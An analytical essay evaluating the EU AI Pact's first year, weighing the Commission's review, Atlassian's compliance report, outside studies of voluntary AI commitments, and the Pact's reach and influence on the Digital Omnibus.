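The case for the Pact depends on four claims: signatories do more before the law binds them than they otherwise would, the public can see whether they did it, the scheme reaches the companies whose preparation matters most, and the regulator learns something useful from signatories. The main evidence is the review the Commission published on 15 December 2025, the day signatories met in Brussels to report on their first year.

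Independent assessments are scarce. No civil society group or member of the European Parliament seems to have published a detailed one, and scholars have mostly mentioned the Pact in passing. Its most vocal defenders are the Commission and the signatories.

### What signatories did in the first year

The European Commission wrote in its review that all signatories had "initiated internal processes" to meet the three core commitments. The AI Office had received 105 reports, and the Pact had more than 230 signatories. The response rate is probably better than it looks, because each company had twelve months to report and only about 115 had signed at the launch. If nearly all the reports came from that first group, about nine in ten of its members had reported. The rate would be lower if some later signatories reported early, and the Commission gives no breakdown.

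The claim about all signatories is harder to accept because more than half had not yet reported, and the Commission does not explain how it knew what they had done. "Initiated" is also a weak standard, since a single meeting about an inventory of AI systems would meet it.

The Commission added that more than half of the signatories had "gone beyond their commitments" with measures such as stronger human oversight, better risk mitigation and more transparency about AI-generated content. But the Pact's own additional commitments cover these subjects, and the Commission had already announced in September 2024 that more than half of the first signatories had chosen some of those commitments. The figure may therefore describe what companies promised at the start rather than what they did during the year.

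In a separate overview of the Pact's achievements, the European Commission repeats that more than half of the companies went further than the mandatory pledges, but gives different examples: sharing literacy practices and free training, helping start-ups and smaller firms, and adapting procedures built for the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. None of these is among the Pact's twenty commitments. The review mentions similar activities but attributes them to "larger organisations" or gives no number. The Commission seems to have used the same statistic for two different sets of activities, so it is unclear what more than half of the companies did.

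Even if every signatory did all that it reported, the review could not show that the Pact was the cause, because it does not compare signatories with companies that stayed out. Meta, for example, did not sign but said it was preparing for the Act. The problem is clearest for AI literacy, on which the Commission reports "strong progress". AI literacy became a legal duty about four months after the first companies signed, so the duty applied for most of their reporting year.

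They also had a commercial reason to train people. *AI Pact Marks First Anniversary* (Lam, 2026) reports that participants at the December event discussed London School of Economics research on the time employees save with AI. Employees who only had the tools saved about five hours a week, while those who also had training saved eleven. An employer that believes those figures would probably offer training without a pledge.

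Lam works on communications and AI ethics at Jus Mundi, a legal technology company that signed early. She concludes that early preparation "creates value beyond compliance". She may well be right, but the more a company gains from preparing, the more likely it is to have done so without the Pact. SAS, which makes data-analysis software, said when it joined that the efforts it was pledging were "already well underway".

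*Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (Brodersen, Caggiano and colleagues, 2025) offers some independent support for the Pact. It argues that hospitals and developers of medical AI need the years before the deadline to build and test their procedures, and it recommends joining the Pact for "peer learning, support, and visibility". But it also warns that compliance with the Act can become a "box ticking" exercise that produces the appearance of safety while missing real harms.

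The warning is about the Act in general, but it also applies to the core commitments, which a company can largely meet with paperwork. Brodersen and colleagues want doctors, lawyers, engineers and ethicists to assess each high-risk system, ideally with a method that their own initiative promotes, and the inventory is at least a first step towards that.

### The report that Atlassian published

The European Commission's main Pact page has the list of signatories and a video of their testimonies, but not their individual reports. At least one company, Atlassian, which makes workplace software such as Jira and Trello, has published its own. Its nineteen-page report, *From Pledges to Practice*, covers the three core commitments and two additional ones.

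| Commitment | What Atlassian reported | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Governance strategy | More than 175 internal reviews of AI products and uses | The blank review form, but not the reviews |
| High-risk mapping | A review before any team gets access to AI models; a usage policy against high-risk uses | The policy, but not the inventory |
| AI literacy | An "AI School" with three levels; a course on AI risks | Very little |
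| Informing deployers | Documents on each AI feature's purpose, limits and handling of data | The documents |
| Telling people they are dealing with AI | Special icons and borders; the footer "Uses AI. Verify results." | The products |

The reviews are the main part of the programme. A team that wants to build, buy or use an AI tool answers open-ended questions about its possible effects and risks, and a working group of lawyers, engineers and managers goes through the answers. Atlassian at first asked as many teams as possible to do this, whatever the risk, and later introduced a lighter version for low-risk uses.

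Atlassian uses the reviews mainly to stay out of the high-risk category. If a project might fall into that category, the reviewers help the team to "reconsider and rework" it. The team may then drop a dangerous feature, which would be a real benefit, or it may do little more than describe the same feature differently. Atlassian doesn't say how many projects its teams changed or abandoned, which would have been more informative than the number of reviews.

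The company also forbids customers to use its AI for "high-impact decision-making", and its software blocks requests that clearly break the rules. Its account of the problems this caused is more useful to other companies than most of what the Commission published. It admits that some users did not understand what counted as high-risk, so they kept rewording blocked requests or asked customer support why they had failed.

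The evidence on training is weaker. About 90 percent of participants in Atlassian's AI School said it had improved their understanding, but the company does not report how many employees took part or whether they passed any test. Much of the curriculum teaches people to build AI features, and a separate course covers the risks.

It is doubtful that the Pact caused much of this. Atlassian published the principles behind the programme in 2023, before the pledges existed. When it announced the report, Atlassian wrote that taking part had "prompted" it to look closely at its "ongoing AI governance programs". The Pact's clearest effect on Atlassian was therefore the report.

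One company's good report is weak evidence about the other 104 companies, since those most willing to publish probably have the most to show. Signing also brings publicity regardless of the result. New Relic's *Advancing Responsible and Ethical AI*, for instance, advertises that it was the only company on the list selling "observability", software for monitoring other software.

### Checking voluntary promises from outside

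Researchers have tested similar promises without relying on companies' reports to a regulator. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the sixteen companies that had accepted the Biden administration's eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outside experts attack its models to find flaws. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, as of the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on about 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

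The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent and Apple last with 13 percent, though Apple had joined only five months before the cut-off. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

A company scored zero when the researchers found too little public evidence, so it may still have acted on the commitment. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security, and most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything. Some high scores are misleading too. Nearly every company got the full score for marking AI-generated audio and images, often because it made no models that produce them.

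Nine of the sixteen companies also signed the AI Pact. They averaged a little under 60 percent, against about 46 percent for the other seven. The Pact can hardly explain the gap, because the evidence stops three months after the signing. At most, the gap suggests that the Pact attracted companies that already disclosed somewhat more. But the groups are tiny, Apple's low score pulls down one group's average, and two non-signatories, Anthropic and Meta, scored 80 and 67 percent.

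The study's recommendations are more relevant to the Pact than its scores. Wang and colleagues want commitments to be precise, suited to each company's place in the supply chain, and open to public verification. The Pact's core commitments are vague, but it does fairly well on the supply chain because it has separate lists for developers and deployers. It also improves on the White House, which set up no monitoring, but the public cannot verify anything through a report that only the AI Office reads. Wang and colleagues also suggest that such reports should clarify whether companies acted differently than they would have without the commitments, which the Commission's review does not address.

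They also warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action when a company has changed nothing. Defenders of the Pact can reply, as the White House could not, that binding rules will follow and expose any company that only pretended to prepare. Euronews' *Unlike the EU, Trump's new AI pact lets tech companies police themselves* (2026) draws a similar contrast between European fines and the White House agreement of September 2026, which is unconnected to the Commission's Pact despite the headline. The defenders' reply is good for transparency, where most of the rules already apply, but weaker for high-risk systems, because the Digital Omnibus delayed those rules until at least December 2027.

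In November 2026, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) used a much broader method, searching Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models and datasets, for references to the AI Act. Of more than 4.2 million "cards", the pages on which developers describe their uploads, only 1,394 (0.033 percent) mentioned the Act in a relevant way. About four-fifths of these contained short statements about compliance or responsibility, which dealt more with who was responsible than with how anyone complied.

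The researchers did not test the Pact's signatories. Their figure is not a compliance rate, because a developer can meet a requirement without naming the law, and a count of mentions can include empty claims. The search also left out cards in languages other than English. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues describe a more demanding approach by Mamirov and others, who scored 100 model cards against the Act's documentation requirements. The cards usually included technical details but largely lacked safety information.

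Researchers could test the Pact's effect by comparing signatories with similar companies that did not sign. They could check whether each company's chatbots identify themselves as AI and whether its product documents explain what the system is bad at. Nobody seems to have made such a comparison.

### Which companies the Pact reaches

The network reaches far more organisations than the pledges do. Its seven webinars had over 36,000 views, an average of about 5,000 each, although one person may account for several views. For a small firm without a legal department, a free explanation from the AI Office may well be more useful than signing a pledge.

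The number of signatories has grown more slowly since the first year. The Commission wrote in December 2025 that new ones were joining "every week", but its list had only about 250 names in late July 2026. That suggests fewer than one a week were joining, unless the list was out of date.

By the European Commission's count, 63 percent of the Pact's signatories come from the EU, 23 percent from the United States and 14 percent from elsewhere. Most are technology companies. Software firms make up 37 percent of signatories, IT services 19 percent, and cloud and telecoms companies 13 percent. Industrial and energy companies account for another 12 percent, and all other sectors, including banking, insurance, healthcare and retail, make up the remaining 19 percent.

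These other sectors include many of the organisations that use AI to make decisions about people, such as lenders and hospitals. Some important ones have joined since the launch, including the insurers Allianz and Generali. The Pact can also reach such organisations through their suppliers. About 77 percent of signatories provide AI systems, and a recruitment-software company like Workday can affect hiring at many employers that have not signed the Pact.

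A voluntary scheme tends to attract companies that find its promises easy to keep. Atlassian, for example, reports that its products and internal uses typically raise no high-risk concerns. A lender with an old credit-scoring system that nobody fully understands has much more to do before the law applies, and much less reason to volunteer a progress report. The Commission has not published how many signatories provide or use high-risk systems, which would be a better measure of the Pact's reach than their nationality. The Pact does not cover frontier models, so the question of whether it changed anything hardly arises for their developers.

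### What the Commission learned

The most tangible result for the European Commission is its repository of AI literacy practices, which contains examples that other organisations can copy. The Commission wrote that signatories' experiences "significantly contributed" to the repository, but did not say how many entries came from signatories. Their reports described awareness campaigns, training for particular groups of staff and guidelines for everyday use of AI. The webinars also helped the Commission design its AI Act Service Desk and an online information platform about the law.

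Signatories also told the Commission that they wanted standards and guidance in good time, found it hard to see how the Act interacted with other laws, and worried about how regulators would treat future AI. Lam mentions "timeline pressures" and a need for clearer guidance among the concerns at the December event. Companies also commented on the cost of compliance. The Commission says signatories' feedback contributed to its proposal for the Digital Omnibus.

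On a favourable reading, the Pact worked here because companies tried to apply the rules early, found that standards were missing and reported the problem while there was still time to act on it. Legislators also cited the missing standards as the reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The signatories did not obviously benefit from the delay, because a company that has already paid for its preparations gains less from it than a competitor that has done nothing.

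On a more suspicious reading, the Pact gave companies another way to weaken a law they had publicly promised to prepare for. The Commission asked them about the financial burden, and legislators then delayed and loosened the duties. Civil society groups could join the network, but job applicants and borrowers had no comparable way to report how a delay would harm them. Softening the literacy duty was especially awkward because the Commission had praised signatories' progress on literacy. However, legislators were thinking partly of smaller firms, and the signatories' success is weak evidence of how those firms would manage.

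The Commission has not disclosed which changes the signatories asked for, so there is not enough evidence to determine whether the Pact changed anything. It was probably not decisive. The standards were late whether or not anyone reported it, and large companies had many other ways to lobby, as Meta's campaign against European regulation showed. If the Commission published the feedback, outsiders could at least see whether signatories had asked for clearer rules or weaker ones.
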